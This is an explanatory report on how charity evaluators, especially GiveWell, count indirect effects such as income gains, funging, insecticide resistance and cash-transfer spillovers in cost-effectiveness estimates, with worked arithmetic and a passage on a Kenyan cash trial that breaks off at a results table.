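# Indirect effects in judging charities: what evaluators count, what they leave out, and what this means for AI safety grants

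## What is an indirect effect, and when does it change which charity is best?

Charity evaluators research charities for donors and estimate how much good each one does with an extra dollar. GiveWell, which focuses on health and poverty in low-income countries, is among the most influential. It directed more than $400 million in 2025 and expects to direct nearly $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*. Its estimates rely on outcomes that researchers can measure, especially deaths. But a child who survives malaria goes on to earn, eat, raise a family and pay taxes, and the money that protected her may have changed what other donors and her government did. These further consequences are the donation's indirect effects. They could be larger than the measured benefit, and some could be bad.

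A donor choosing between two charities needs to know whether counting indirect effects would change which one does more good. Sometimes it would not, and the donor can identify those cases with simple arithmetic.

### One bednet, followed outward

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys insecticide-treated bednets. The money pays for campaigns across the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that each additional net costs about $6. The grant buys 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, because it compares the outcome with what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual). Without the grant, the Global Fund, an international health financier, would have bought some of the nets itself, using roughly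 $115 million that it will now spend on delivery.

GiveWell expects the grant to avert 67,000 deaths, or about one for every 690 additional nets and every $4,100 spent. Those averted deaths are the direct effect, which is the outcome the programme's designers intend for the people it reaches. An indirect effect is any further consequence, whether for the same people later or for anyone else. GiveWell's older name for it is "flow-through effect".

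The most immediate indirect effects are on the children themselves. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) estimates that each case of malaria averted before the age of 15 raises adult income by 0.6% over a forty-year career. This gain is small for one person, but nets prevent far more illness than death. In Uganda, before adjustments, a million dollars averts about 80,000 childhood cases and about 360 deaths, and the income gains make up 32% of the benefits in the model.

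People close to the child gain as well. She will share her later earnings with a family, and GiveWell doubles the income benefit to allow for this. Her neighbours may catch less malaria because treated nets reduce the number of mosquitoes in the area. Effects like these on household members or neighbouring villages are called spillovers.

Later consequences are harder to trace. The philosopher Hilary Greaves uses this same charity as her example in *Cluelessness* (2016). A saved child adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years and may have children of her own. Lower child mortality also affects how many children other parents have. A larger, healthier population may enlarge an economy or spread its land and capital more thinly. More people also eat more food, and people tend to eat more meat, eggs and fish as they grow richer, so some of the consequences fall on farmed animals.

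Charities can also affect what governments do. Greaves cites the political scientist Emily Clough's worry that when outsiders fund front-line health services, governments may become less inclined to provide them and citizens less inclined to demand them. The Congo grant raises similar practical concerns. GiveWell will supply roughly two thirds of the money for this round of campaigns, and it acknowledges that other funders could cut their commitments in response. The grant would also support 31 campaigns, up from 21 in the previous funding cycle, which could overburden the national malaria programme and harm its other work.

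Evaluators already count some indirect effects. GiveWell's model, for example, includes later income and how it is shared within the family. Indirect effects can also be near in time and place, since a neighbour may benefit in the same week as the child.

### Putting different outcomes on one scale

GiveWell compares programmes that provide nets, vitamin supplements or cash payments by building a cost-effectiveness analysis, a model that estimates how much good a programme does per dollar. The model needs moral weights, which are numbers for how much one outcome is worth relative to another. GiveWell gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On that scale, in its 2023 report on nets, it gave 116 to preventing the death of a child under five from malaria and 73 to preventing the death of someone older. These weights are value judgements, and a reader who rejects them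 will reach different totals from the same evidence.

GiveWell then expresses each result as a multiple of a benchmark, the value per dollar of extra consumption for people living on $2.15 a day (in dollars adjusted for local prices). Its best guess for the Congo grant is 16x, meaning sixteen times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. GiveWell (2026) puts the benchmark at about 0.003 units per dollar, or roughly $330 per unit. GiveWell deliberately leaves out of the benchmark the lower mortality, better health and benefits to the wider community that might follow from the cash.

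The funding bar is the multiple a programme must reach to receive money. It changes, partly because GiveWell can be less selective when it expects more funds. GiveWell's bar was 8x in November 2025 and has been 6x since May 2026. Coefficient Giving, which co-funded the Congo grant, sets its bar in its own units and is halving it from about 2,000x to about 1,000x.

### When the ranking changes

Write D for the direct good that a programme does per dollar, and I₁, I₂ and so on for its indirect effects, each with a plus or a minus sign. Its total value per dollar is

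V = D + I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ

Suppose Charity A does 10 units of direct good per dollar and Charity B does 8. An evaluator who counts only direct good recommends A. The table shows each charity's total good under several assumptions about its indirect effects, which are stated as a share of its direct good.

| Indirect effects | A | B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | A |
| +50% for both | 15 | 12 | A |
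| −30% for A, +20% for B | 7 | 9.6 | B |
| −120% for A, none for B | −2 | 8 | B, and A is harmful |
| −120% for both | −2 | −1.6 | Neither |

If two charities' indirect effects are the same percentage of their direct good, counting them doesn't change which charity is better, as long as they don't cancel out all the direct good. If the percentages differ, the ranking can reverse, and the difference needed depends on how far apart the charities are in direct good. Suppose charity A has no indirect effects. If A does 25% more direct good than charity B, B overtakes it once B's indirect effects exceed 25% of B's direct good. If A does ten times as much direct good as B, B's indirect effects must exceed 900% of its direct good. An evaluator can therefore ignore much larger indirect effects when one charity is far ahead in direct good than when the two are close.

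The ranking also stays the same if every dollar does the same absolute amount of indirect good at either charity. Adding 20 units to each gives 30 for A and 28 for B. A is still better, but its lead shrinks from 25% to 7%, so a donor who picks B by mistake loses a smaller share of the good they could have done.

Commenters on GiveWell's 2013 post *Flow-through effects* discussed how often real charities meet these conditions. In the post, co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggested that indirect benefits might be much larger than direct ones. Nick Beckstead, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, replied that the natural starting point was to assume the two are proportional. If solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, he would expect ten times the indirect effects too, unless the people helped are unusually well placed to help others. He proposed adding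 a "flow-through ratio", the indirect good per unit of direct good, to the factors donors use to compare causes.

Karnofsky replied with a case where proportionality fails. Suppose we have a 10% chance of solving problem X, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving problem Y, which would save a million. Counting only direct effects, trying to solve X saves 100 expected lives and trying to solve Y saves 1,000. Now suppose each person saved has a 1% chance of taking up the remaining problem, with the same odds of success as ours. Solving X would then create about a 1% chance of solving Y, or 10,000 expected lives. Because we have only a 10% chance of solving X, this adds 1,000 to X's expected total, making it roughly equal to Y's. (Karnofsky wrote that X comes out about ten times better, which seems to overlook the 10% chance of solving X.) Beckstead thought the example applied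 only where success is more or less all-or-nothing and extremely world-changing, and Karnofsky agreed.

A more ordinary reason to doubt proportionality is that programmes differ in kind. A programme that averts children's deaths changes the number of people alive much more than one that raises incomes or treats depression. Any effects of population size on food, land and public services therefore matter a lot for the first programme and hardly at all for the second, so the same percentage adjustment can't account for them in both. Among charities that all distribute nets in similar places, it is much safer to assume that indirect effects are an equal share of direct effects.

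### Judging against a fixed bar

Leaving out the same proportion of indirect benefits from every programme can still mislead an evaluator who has to accept or reject programmes one at a time. Suppose a programme is rated at 8x but has uncounted indirect benefits worth another 50%, so its full value is 12x. An evaluator with a bar of 10x would wrongly reject it, even if rival programmes are missing the same 50%.

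This mistake occurs only if the bar stays where it is. If the evaluator set the bar purely by where the budget runs out, counting the missing 50% for every programme would raise it from 10x to 15x, and the same programmes would still get the money. But the bar also helps decide whether to spend the money now, save it for later or leave it for a quite different cause, and the missing benefits don't cancel out in those comparisons.

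What an evaluator counts can decide whether a grant clears the bar for funding. In December 2024, when its bar was 8x, GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant for malaria nets. In the worked example for Nigeria in GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, averting the death of a child under five cost about $5,875. With a moral weight of 116, that comes to 0.02 units per dollar, or 6x, which is below the bar. But averting those deaths accounted for only half of the modelled benefits. Averting deaths at older ages accounted for 20% and higher adult income for 30%, and including them brings the figure to about 12x. GiveWell then added 53% for further benefits and downsides. It took off 4% for factors specific to the charity, then another 15% for funging, its word for displacing money that other funders would have spent, which left 15x. It set leverage, the opposite effect of drawing in other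 funders' money, at zero.

On these numbers, averted deaths at all ages come to about 8.4x on their own, and the two deductions reduce that to just under 7x. Adding the gains in later income raises it to nearly 10x. Counting only deaths would therefore have put the Nigerian campaigns below the bar, and including the income gains lifts them above it. That is uncomfortable because GiveWell itself calls the evidence for the income effect speculative and is nervous about giving it so large a share of the total.

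Indirect effects are less likely to change the decision on a programme far from the bar. The Congo grant, at 16x against a bar of 6x, would still qualify unless uncounted harms cancelled more than 62% of its estimated value. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, remains below the bar at 3x to 4x, even though new evidence on local economies, consumption and child mortality led GiveWell to rate its programme three to four times higher than before.

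### Cluelessness

The arithmetic so far assumes that someone can put at least a rough number on each indirect effect. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we know too little about most consequences of our actions for consequences to guide us. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and Greaves separates two versions of it. The first concerns effects we have no way to foresee. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive and so alters history permanently. These effects are unlikely to cancel out, because the sum of many random gains and losses tends to drift further from zero as their number grows. But we have no more reason to expect a future dictator from helping than from walking past, so for Greaves such effects do not change the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their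 probability. The second version is harder, because the indirect effects have identifiable causes. Bednets save children and so change the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Foreign money for health services may also weaken a government's own provision. Such effects may outweigh the benefit to the child, and an evaluator has no good reason to assume that they cancel out.

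In 2013, people who agreed on much else disagreed about whether further research into indirect effects would help. *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013) is the transcript of a call between Karnofsky, Beckstead, Carl Shulman, Robert Wiblin and Paul Christiano. One participant suggested that future work on bednets should focus less on refining the number of deaths averted per dollar and more on how lower infant mortality affects a country over 50, 100 or 1,000 years. Karnofsky accepted that such questions were very important, but he doubted that an hour spent on them would teach GiveWell as much as an hour spent finding out which causes other funders had neglected. He also did not expect to trust a rough calculation about the far future enough to drop a promising cause because of it.

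## How do charity evaluators decide which indirect effects to count?

Karnofsky doubted that GiveWell would learn much by estimating effects a century away. But GiveWell still has to decide how to treat nearer effects, such as the medical bills a family avoids when a child doesn't catch malaria. Its staff calculate some of these step by step in the cost-effectiveness analysis, add others at the end as a rough percentage, and leave out the rest.

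### What GiveWell models, adjusts for and leaves out

In its model of bednets, GiveWell calculates three benefits explicitly, each from its own inputs: deaths averted among children under five, deaths averted at older ages, and higher adult income. In Uganda, for example, GiveWell estimates that a million dollars spent on nets averts 294 deaths of children under five, before adjustments. Malaria kills about 0.3 older people for every young child it kills, and GiveWell assumes that nets protect older people 80% as well as young children, partly because older people go to bed later. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 70 more deaths averted.

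GiveWell accounts for other effects with percentage adjustments, which it describes as rough best guesses. The table gives the figures for Uganda in December 2023. Some adjustments cover indirect effects, such as the treatment costs families avoid, and others correct for weaknesses in the model, such as its use of national averages.

| Effect or correction | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Treatment costs and carers' lost time avoided | +20% |
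| Less illness from malaria | +9% |
| Less short-term anaemia | +9% |
| Fewer stillbirths | +9% |
| Insecticide resistance already present in the original trials | +5% |
| Investment of higher adult income | +3% |
| Fewer cases of other mosquito-borne diseases | +2% |
| Nets going to worse-affected areas than the national average | +2% |
| Differences between mosquito species | −2% |
| Weaker immunity later in childhood | −4% |
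| Extra money reaching lower-priority areas | −15% |
| Total | +38% |

Preventing the deaths of young children makes the Ugandan programme worth about 10x the benchmark, and the other two modelled benefits bring it to about 17x. The 38% adjustment raises that to about 23x. GiveWell then takes off 4% for weaknesses in the charity's monitoring and 32% for the likely response of other funders, which leaves 15.5x.

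GiveWell leaves out altogether any effect that it is unsure how to interpret, expects to be very small or has covered elsewhere. It ignores allergic reactions and fires because it has seen little sign that mosquito nets often cause them. It doesn't separately estimate gains in adults' productivity, because the trial it studied closely gave only weak evidence of a gain and its figure for treatment costs already covers some missed work. It also leaves out the fertility offset (parents having fewer births when fewer children die), partly because donors with different ethical views will disagree about whether it makes the programme less valuable.

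GiveWell treats insecticide resistance in all these ways. Its model explicitly reduces the effectiveness of nets by 4% to 33%, depending on the place and the type of net, because many mosquitoes now survive the insecticide. The 5% in the table is an upward adjustment, because some mosquitoes in the original trials may already have been resistant. GiveWell leaves out the resistance that its own nets may help to create in future, which is the only one of the three that is an indirect effect of the grant.

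Fishing is another excluded effect. Some people fish with the free nets they receive, and the fine mesh catches very young fish. In its 2023 report, GiveWell judged that this was unlikely to be widespread, but in April 2024 it paid for a short check. Rethink Priorities' *Impact of mosquito nets on fisheries* reports the result of that check, which took 16 hours. About 1% of people in Africa fish, and in one survey of lakeside villages in Benin, two thirds of respondents used mosquito nets to do it. If fishers across Africa did the same, about 0.7% of the population would be fishing with mosquito nets, using 1.2% of all nets. The researchers thought the true share of people fishing with mosquito nets could be as high as 5%.

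The researchers found no quantitative evidence that mosquito nets had depleted any fishery. The harm depends largely on whether catching young fish does lasting damage, which fisheries scientists dispute. They estimated very roughly that a severe collapse in fish stocks could leave another 10% to 15% of households short of food. If fish stocks are fragile, a small share of nets could do a lot of harm, so GiveWell can't dismiss the problem just because few people fish with mosquito nets.

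### How GiveWell scores an effect it has not modelled

GiveWell used a scoring sheet to set many of its percentage adjustments. Staff first guessed how much an effect would change the programme's total value if they modelled it properly. These guesses fell into four bands: very low (under 15%), medium (15% to 25%), high (25% to 50%) and very high (over 50%). Staff then scored the effect on three criteria.

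| Score | Can the estimate be objectively justified? | How easy is it to model? | How do GiveWell's other models treat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not really | Impossible to model with reasonable accuracy | Not used |
| 1 | It is a guess, or the evidence is non-experimental or very contradictory | The method is unclear and would add a lot of complexity | They leave it out, though it is equally relevant to them |
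| 2 | It extrapolates from direct evidence, or the evidence is mixed or quasi-experimental | The method is clear but adds substantial complexity | They include it but it matters half as much here, or they omit it but it matters twice as much here |
| 3 | There is strong direct evidence, or the effect is obvious | The method is clear and simple | They include it |

Each point is worth 10% of the original guess. GiveWell staff guessed that preventing stillbirths would add 10% to the value of nets. This effect scored 3 on every criterion, so it kept 90% of the guess and entered the model as +9%. They guessed 15% for reduced illness from malaria, which scored 3 for evidence, 2 for ease of modelling and 1 for consistency, so it kept 60% and also entered as +9%. Sanjay Joshi of SoGive, a group that analyses charities, reproduced the sheet's more than 60 entries in a submission to GiveWell's 2022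 contest for criticisms of its work.

Staff discount speculative effects much more heavily. They guessed that deworming's long-run benefits, apart from income, might be worth 40% of the programme's value. They could not justify the figure or see how to model the effect, and it scored only one point, which reduced it to 4%. For the effect of nets on fertility, they entered a question mark instead of a guess, so there was no figure to multiply by the 30% weight.

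Only the first criterion is about whether the estimate is right. Being hard to quantify does not make an effect smaller. The consistency score makes sense for ranking similar charities, but it makes less sense for judging one programme against a fixed bar.

The estimate for treatment costs suggests how far off this method can be. On the 2022 sheet, staff guessed 10%, which fell to 6% after weighting by the scores. By December 2023 GiveWell had modelled the savings for several programmes. The results were all around 20%, so it adopted that figure for every top charity that works on child health. The new figure was twice the original guess and more than three times the weighted one.

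GiveWell has changed the sheet's name and contents over the years, calling it "Inclusion/Exclusion" in an early workbook and "Supplemental intervention-level adjustments" in a later one. In July 2024, GiveWell marked the version described here as out of date and directed readers to a newer sheet. GiveWell's more recent model for nets still draws on a shared analysis of supplemental adjustments.

### Counting other funders' money

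GiveWell separately estimates how other funders respond to its grants, an effect known as funging. In Uganda, it estimates that a million dollars spent on nets produces 76,545 units of value. It also thinks there is a 40% chance that, without its money, the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative would have paid for the same nets. In that case, the grant only frees those funders' money for other work, which GiveWell values at about a fifth as much per dollar, or 15,433 units in total. This is 61,112 units less than the original estimate. A 40% chance of losing 61,112 units is an expected loss of 24,445 units, or 32% of the original value.

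In general, if p is the chance that someone else would have paid, v is the value per dollar of the programme and c is the value per dollar of whatever the other funder does with the freed money, then

share of value lost = p × (1 − c/v)

In Uganda, the loss from displacing other funders' money is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2), or 32%. It would be zero if their next-best project were as good as nets, and 40% if that project were worthless.

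Leverage, the drawing in of other money, is a tiny deduction in this model, though it usually counts in a programme's favour. Each million dollars for nets leads the Ugandan government to contribute about $47,000 in staff time and other resources. GiveWell leaves these resources out of the cost of a net, which already counts their benefit, so it subtracts the good the government would otherwise have done with them. GiveWell estimates this loss at 236 units and multiplies it by 60%, the chance that the campaign would not have happened anyway. The resulting deduction is 142 units, or about 0.2% of the programme's value.

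The funging estimate is much less certain than its decimal places imply, because nobody can observe what the Global Fund would have done. The 25th to 75th percentile range of GiveWell staff's beliefs about the Ugandan deduction is 14% to 58%. Going from the low end of that range to the high end lowers the programme from 20x to 10x. The same percentile range for all the percentage adjustments in the table above, taken together, moves it only between 14x and 17x.

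### What GiveWell found when it checked its own work

Between August and November 2023, GiveWell asked teams of about five researchers to spend two weeks on each of its four top charities, looking for flaws in the case for funding them ("red teaming"). GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) lists 14 problems and counts four of them as mistakes. Several of the 14 concern effects that a model of a single programme tends to miss. In *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), GiveWell scored its progress on each problem from 0 (none) to 10 (completely resolved).

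One of the four mistakes was failing to estimate how programmes overlap. Some children who receive vitamin A supplements also receive azithromycin, an antibiotic that reduces child deaths, and the two programmes can't both save the same child. GiveWell found that ignoring this overlap could overstate the cost-effectiveness of vitamin A by about 15%, although it gives the figure as 20% elsewhere in the same review. It did a similar calculation for nets and malaria vaccines in Burkina Faso. Children eligible for the vaccine account for 60% of deaths under five, the vaccine should reach about 60% of eligible children, and it should cut mortality among those vaccinated by 40%. Multiplying these figures suggests that vaccines would prevent 14% of potential malaria deaths before any nets arrived.

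Overlap between programs can also lower costs. Delivering vitamin A through existing malaria campaigns in Nigeria cut the cost per supplement from $0.65 to $0.50. GiveWell gave itself 7 out of 10 for this work.

A second problem was inconsistency between models. Malaria can weaken a child who then dies of another disease, and the records will list that disease as the cause. GiveWell calls these "indirect deaths", although this report counts averting them as part of a net's direct effect. For each recorded malaria death, GiveWell adds 0.75 of a death from another cause. It chose this number by weighing up trials that implied a ratio of up to 1.5, malaria experts who suggested 0.5 to 1, and its own estimate of 2.7 for the diseases that chlorinated water prevents. The red team pointed out that nobody had checked whether the ratios for water and malaria programmes should differ so much.

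GiveWell's multiplier for indirect deaths had implausibly implied that malaria was involved in almost all child deaths in some Nigerian states. GiveWell now uses a smaller multiplier where recorded malaria deaths are already high. In Lagos, the multiplier adds about 40%, down from 75%. GiveWell rated its progress on consistency at 8 out of 10, but partly for making its estimates of later income more uniform. It has done no further systematic research on whether the indirect-death multipliers are right.

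GiveWell made less progress on how its grants affect other funders, and scored itself 5 out of 10. It paid the Center for Global Development, a think tank, $197,000 to ask other funders and health ministries how they choose what to support. It had also planned to check whether anyone else paid for campaigns it nearly funded, which would test the guesses behind the funging adjustment fairly directly. GiveWell postponed this and most of its other work on the question when the United States cut its foreign aid. In the meantime, it has made some grants that partners must partly return if US funding resumes in time.

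The lowest score, 4 out of 10, was for factors the models may leave out. The main one was herd immunity, the protection that vaccinating a child gives to people she would otherwise have infected. GiveWell had thought it might be understating the benefits of vaccination by 40% to 100%. After speaking to disease modellers, it now expects herd immunity to add only 10% to 25% to the deaths averted directly. In its old scoring sheet, GiveWell had cut a 25% guess for herd immunity to 12.5%, which was fairly close to the later estimate. GiveWell has not yet examined whether it treats spillovers consistently between health programmes and cash transfers.

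GiveWell estimates that the red teaming led to about $37 million in additional grants in 2024 and prevented about $20 million in others, out of roughly $340 million. Most of the change came from checking estimates of disease against more than one source. GiveWell names no grant that changed because of its work on overlaps, indirect deaths or disease transmission. For nets, GiveWell found that 23% to 29% of young children in four countries would use nets from other sources if there were no net campaigns. This lowered its estimate of cost-effectiveness by 20% to 25%, but every planned grant still qualified.

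How much such corrections matter depends on where GiveWell sets its bar. As of September 2026 the bar is still 6x, so a 25% reduction would change the decision only for a programme that GiveWell had rated between 6x and 8x. Ratings also depend on the benchmark, which GiveWell based on GiveDirectly's cash programme until November 2025. GiveWell raised its estimate of that programme three- to fourfold but kept the benchmark near its old value. Had the benchmark risen by as much, a health programme rated at 12x would have fallen to between 3x and 4x. Keeping the benchmark stable makes ratings comparable over time, but it also means that GiveWell credits health programmes with several indirect benefits while measuring them against a benchmark that includes none.

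### Where other evaluators draw the line

Ambitious Impact, which researches ideas for new charities and helps people start them, tries to include only effects that would still change a programme's total impact by roughly 10% or more after a discount for uncertainty. This keeps its researchers from spending weeks on remote possibilities.

A cut-off like this would substantially lower GiveWell's estimate for Uganda, from 15.5x to about 12x. Only two of the eleven adjustments in the table are as large as 10%: the 20% increase for treatment costs and the 15% deduction for extra money reaching lower-priority areas. Keeping only those two would shrink the total adjustment from 38% to 5%. Each of the other nine has little effect by itself, but most of them raise the estimate.

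GiveWell uses a similar threshold for overlaps. It adjusts for another programme when it expects that programme to reduce the treatable disease by more than 10%. Programmes that only indirectly prevent malaria deaths are below this threshold, since each makes nets about 5% less cost-effective. Together, such programmes might reduce the value of nets by up to 20%. GiveWell doesn't model these overlaps because the estimates are very uncertain and would rarely change how health programmes rank. It accepts that the overlaps could matter more when it compares health programmes with ones that raise incomes.

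Evaluators in other fields can't treat indirect effects as small corrections. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has recommended climate charities largely because they might influence government policy and other people's spending, and this influence is most of their expected benefit. Animal Charity Evaluators considers a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness and its theory of change, the chain of steps by which its work should help animals. Rethink Priorities released a model in 2023 that compares work on global health, animal welfare and existential risk. It runs many simulations with inputs drawn from ranges of values, so users can see the spread of results as well as the average.

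### Shrinking speculative estimates

Evaluators have a good reason to discount uncertain estimates. When they choose the programmes with the highest estimates, they tend to choose ones they have overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose five programmes are all truly worth 8x, but an evaluator mistakenly rates them at 5x, 7x, 8x, 9x and 12x. With a bar of 10x, it funds only the last one and expects 50% more good than it will get. The problem gets worse as estimates get noisier, so estimates of speculative indirect effects are especially likely to mislead.

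The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is what the evaluator would have believed before seeing the new evidence. Suppose a study suggests that a programme's effects on neighbours add 40% to its direct benefits, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. The evaluator's experience of similar programmes suggests that such effects average zero and typically vary by about 10 points either way. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the weight on the study is

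w = 10² / (10² + 20²) = 0.2

The revised estimate is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 0%, or 8%. A programme with direct benefits worth 8x would then be worth 8.6x. Using the study's raw estimate of 40% would have made it worth 11.2x, above a bar of 10x. A more precise study, with a standard error of 5 points, would get a weight of 0.8, so the evaluator would count an effect of 32%.

GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that GiveWell adjusts uncertain inputs informally, one at a time. For example, one trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. Nobody has replicated the result, and it seems too large given the trial's modest effects on outcomes such as schooling. GiveWell therefore counts only 13% of it, a gain of 1.3%.

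Noah Haber, a winner of the 2022 contest, proposed a stricter approach in which GiveWell would put a range on every input, simulate the results and judge each programme by a pessimistic figure, such as the one that only 20% of simulations fall below. GiveWell rejected this because it already discounts the inputs and would be penalising uncertain programmes twice. It also finds it easier to judge whether a single input is plausible than whether a final multiple is. But it admits it can't show its discounts are the right size, since it rarely learns the true values.

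The result also depends on the starting value that the estimates shrink towards. Joshi argued that GiveWell's scoring sheet implicitly assumes that every unmodelled effect is zero until there is evidence for it. This is cautious for a possible benefit, such as deworming reducing HIV, but it favours the charity when the effect is a possible harm, because the weaker the evidence of harm, the better the charity looks. Joshi counted 18 negative adjustments on the sheet and thought that zero was often an unreasonable starting point for them. Few people would assume, for instance, that mass deworming has no chance of causing drug resistance.

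The largest of these harms, on GiveWell's raw guesses, was that many children would get deworming pills from somewhere else anyway. GiveWell guessed that this reduced the programme's value by 35%, then gave the guess a weight of 40%, which left a deduction of 14%. If GiveWell had started from a typical loss of 20% instead of zero, the same weight would have given

0.4 × (−35%) + 0.6 × (−20%) = −26%

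Joshi built a separate model of the problem and got a deduction of 11.7%, close to GiveWell's figure. He attributed the similarity to chance, because the two methods had little in common and several of his inputs were guesses. In a much cruder test on New Incentives, a charity that pays parents to have their children vaccinated, replacing weighted guesses with raw ones lowered estimated cost-effectiveness by 8%.

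GiveWell has recognised elsewhere that an estimate shouldn't always start from zero. Its test data on insecticide resistance were so noisy that it cut its estimate of nets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. GiveWell proposed to correct this by moving each country's figure towards the regional average, or by using another group's model that does something similar. The same approach could work for indirect effects if evaluators have enough comparable programmes to estimate an average, but they have very little data on how nets affect fish stocks or future insecticide resistance.

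Leaving an effect out of a model is equivalent to being certain that it is zero. GiveWell acknowledges that carefully discounting the other inputs can't correct for this. Simulations can't either, because they only vary what is already in the model. GiveWell partly addresses the problem by asking experts whether a programme makes sense to them and looking at the charity's track record. Joshi would rather GiveWell spent more research time on the largest possible harms, starting with the two or so whose raw guesses are well above 10%.

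## What happened when the spillovers of cash transfers were measured?

GiveWell used to assume that giving cash to poor households slightly harmed their neighbours. According to GiveDirectly, GiveWell lowered its estimate of the charity's value by 5% to account for this. Transfers could help or harm neighbours. When a household spends its transfer at a village shop, the shopkeeper has more to spend too, but if he raises his prices, customers who received nothing are worse off. Researchers have since tested this in a large randomised trial in Kenya, and GiveWell now assumes a large gain instead of a small loss. GiveWell's *GiveDirectly’s Cash for Poverty Relief Program* (2024) values the benefit to non-recipients at about 60% to 70% of the benefit to recipients.

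### How the trial detected spillovers

Most trials of cash transfers compare people who receive money with others nearby who don't. If the money also helps the neighbours, the comparison group gains too. Researchers then underestimate the effect on recipients and miss the effect on everyone else. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, avoided this problem by randomly varying how much cash each area received.

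The study covered 653 villages in Siaya County, western Kenya, each with about 100 households. The researchers randomly assigned groups of villages to high or low saturation, then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in high-saturation areas and one third in low-saturation areas to receive cash. In the chosen villages, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, a rough sign of poverty that applied to about a third of households. Among households that received nothing, some therefore had, by chance, more cash arriving around them than others, and the researchers could measure the spillover by comparing the two groups.

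After accounting for all the cash arriving within 2 km, the researchers found that local business revenue had risen by 65% in villages that received cash and by 48% in villages that didn't. A simple comparison of the two groups would have suggested that cash did nothing for trade, because their revenue was about the same.

The transfers were very large relative to the local economy. More than 10,500 households each received the equivalent of nine months' spending. In the peak year, the cash amounted to about 16% of output in the villages that received it, but less than 0.1% of Kenya's.

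### What happened to neighbours and prices

About 18 months after the transfers began, recipients and non-recipients were both spending 13% more than they otherwise would have. Non-recipients had not run down their savings or borrowed more, and recipients had given them very little. Most of the non-recipients' extra income came from wages. There were about four non-recipient households near each recipient household, so small gains for each non-recipient household could add up to a large total.

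Egger and colleagues summarised the total with a multiplier, the extra local output over 29 months divided by the cash transferred. They estimated it at 2.5, so each dollar of cash led to about $2.50 of local output after inflation. A simple calculation suggests how this could happen. Recipients spent about 93 cents of each dollar within 27 months, and roughly 76 cents of it paid for work and goods produced locally. If the people who earned that money spent the same share locally, and so on, the total would be

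0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

The researchers estimated the multiplier in two ways, getting 2.58 by adding up spending and 2.47 by adding up income. Both estimates were imprecise. Their average has a standard error of 1.39, which gives a 95% range from about −0.2 to 5.2. If the true multiplier were 1, the researchers would get an average at least this high about 14% of the time.

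Much of the uncertainty comes from the first months, when recipients probably spent the most but the researchers surveyed few of them. Leaving out the first nine months lowers the estimates to 2.07 and 1.44. Filling the gap with spending data from an earlier trial raises the spending-based estimate to 3.14. The headline figure also changed between drafts. *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) had put it at 2.7, and another version by Egger and colleagues from the same month put it at 2.4. The evidence that non-recipients spent more is considerably stronger than the evidence for any particular multiplier.

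Rising prices could have wiped out these gains, so the researchers tracked 70 products in 61 markets every month for at least two years. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average, and by less than 1% even when the most cash was arriving. The economists Kim and VanVuren call it surprising that trials show a large multiplier with almost no effect on prices.

Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had spare capacity. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour. The owner of a grain mill, for example, spends much of the day waiting, so he can serve more customers without hiring anyone or buying another mill. GiveWell reports that the team later tested this idea by surveying small businesses, and 40% said that producing 10% more would cost them nothing extra.

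The gains went mostly to better-off neighbours. Households without thatched roofs, which didn't qualify for cash, spent $411 more a year (adjusted for local prices). Households that would have qualified but lived in villages without transfers spent only $21 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may help explain why an earlier GiveDirectly trial in Kenya found losses among non-recipients. Its researchers surveyed only the poorer ones, who after three years were consuming 16% less than similar households in other villages. The researchers also assumed that cash had no effect on villages about a kilometre away, which now looks doubtful.

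Paul Niehaus, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, also co-founded GiveDirectly. The research team published its plan before analysing the data. GiveWell paid an outside researcher, Michael Wiebe, to reanalyse the results, and he found no major problems.

### Fewer infant deaths

Years later, some of the same researchers asked families in the trial about births and deaths. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) uses the records they collected, which cover more than 100,000 births. Among recipient households with a birth during the transfer period, deaths before age one fell by 48%, from roughly 40 per 1,000 births to about 21. Deaths before age five fell by 45%. Both results remain statistically significant after adjusting for the testing of several outcomes, but the paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

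The benefit disappeared when a household's last payment came before the third trimester of pregnancy. Women who were in the third trimester or had recently given birth worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of about half, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. Deaths also fell in areas far from hospitals, where women did not use more healthcare, so rest and better nutrition may have helped.

Families temporarily had about 10% more births, which could have changed the mix of children born. But deaths fell most among children whose mothers were already pregnant when they learned they would get the money. The fall was also largest in households whose spending rose least. Some families apparently used the cash to let a pregnant woman stop working, a benefit that researchers miss if they only measure consumption.

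### How GiveWell's estimate tripled

GiveWell combined this evidence in October 2024, using early results on child deaths. The table gives its estimate for $1 million spent in Rwanda, the middle of the five countries it modelled.

| Benefit | Units of value | Multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' consumption | 5,736 | 1.7x |
| Non-recipients' consumption | 3,630 | 1.1x |
| Fewer deaths | 856 | 0.3x |
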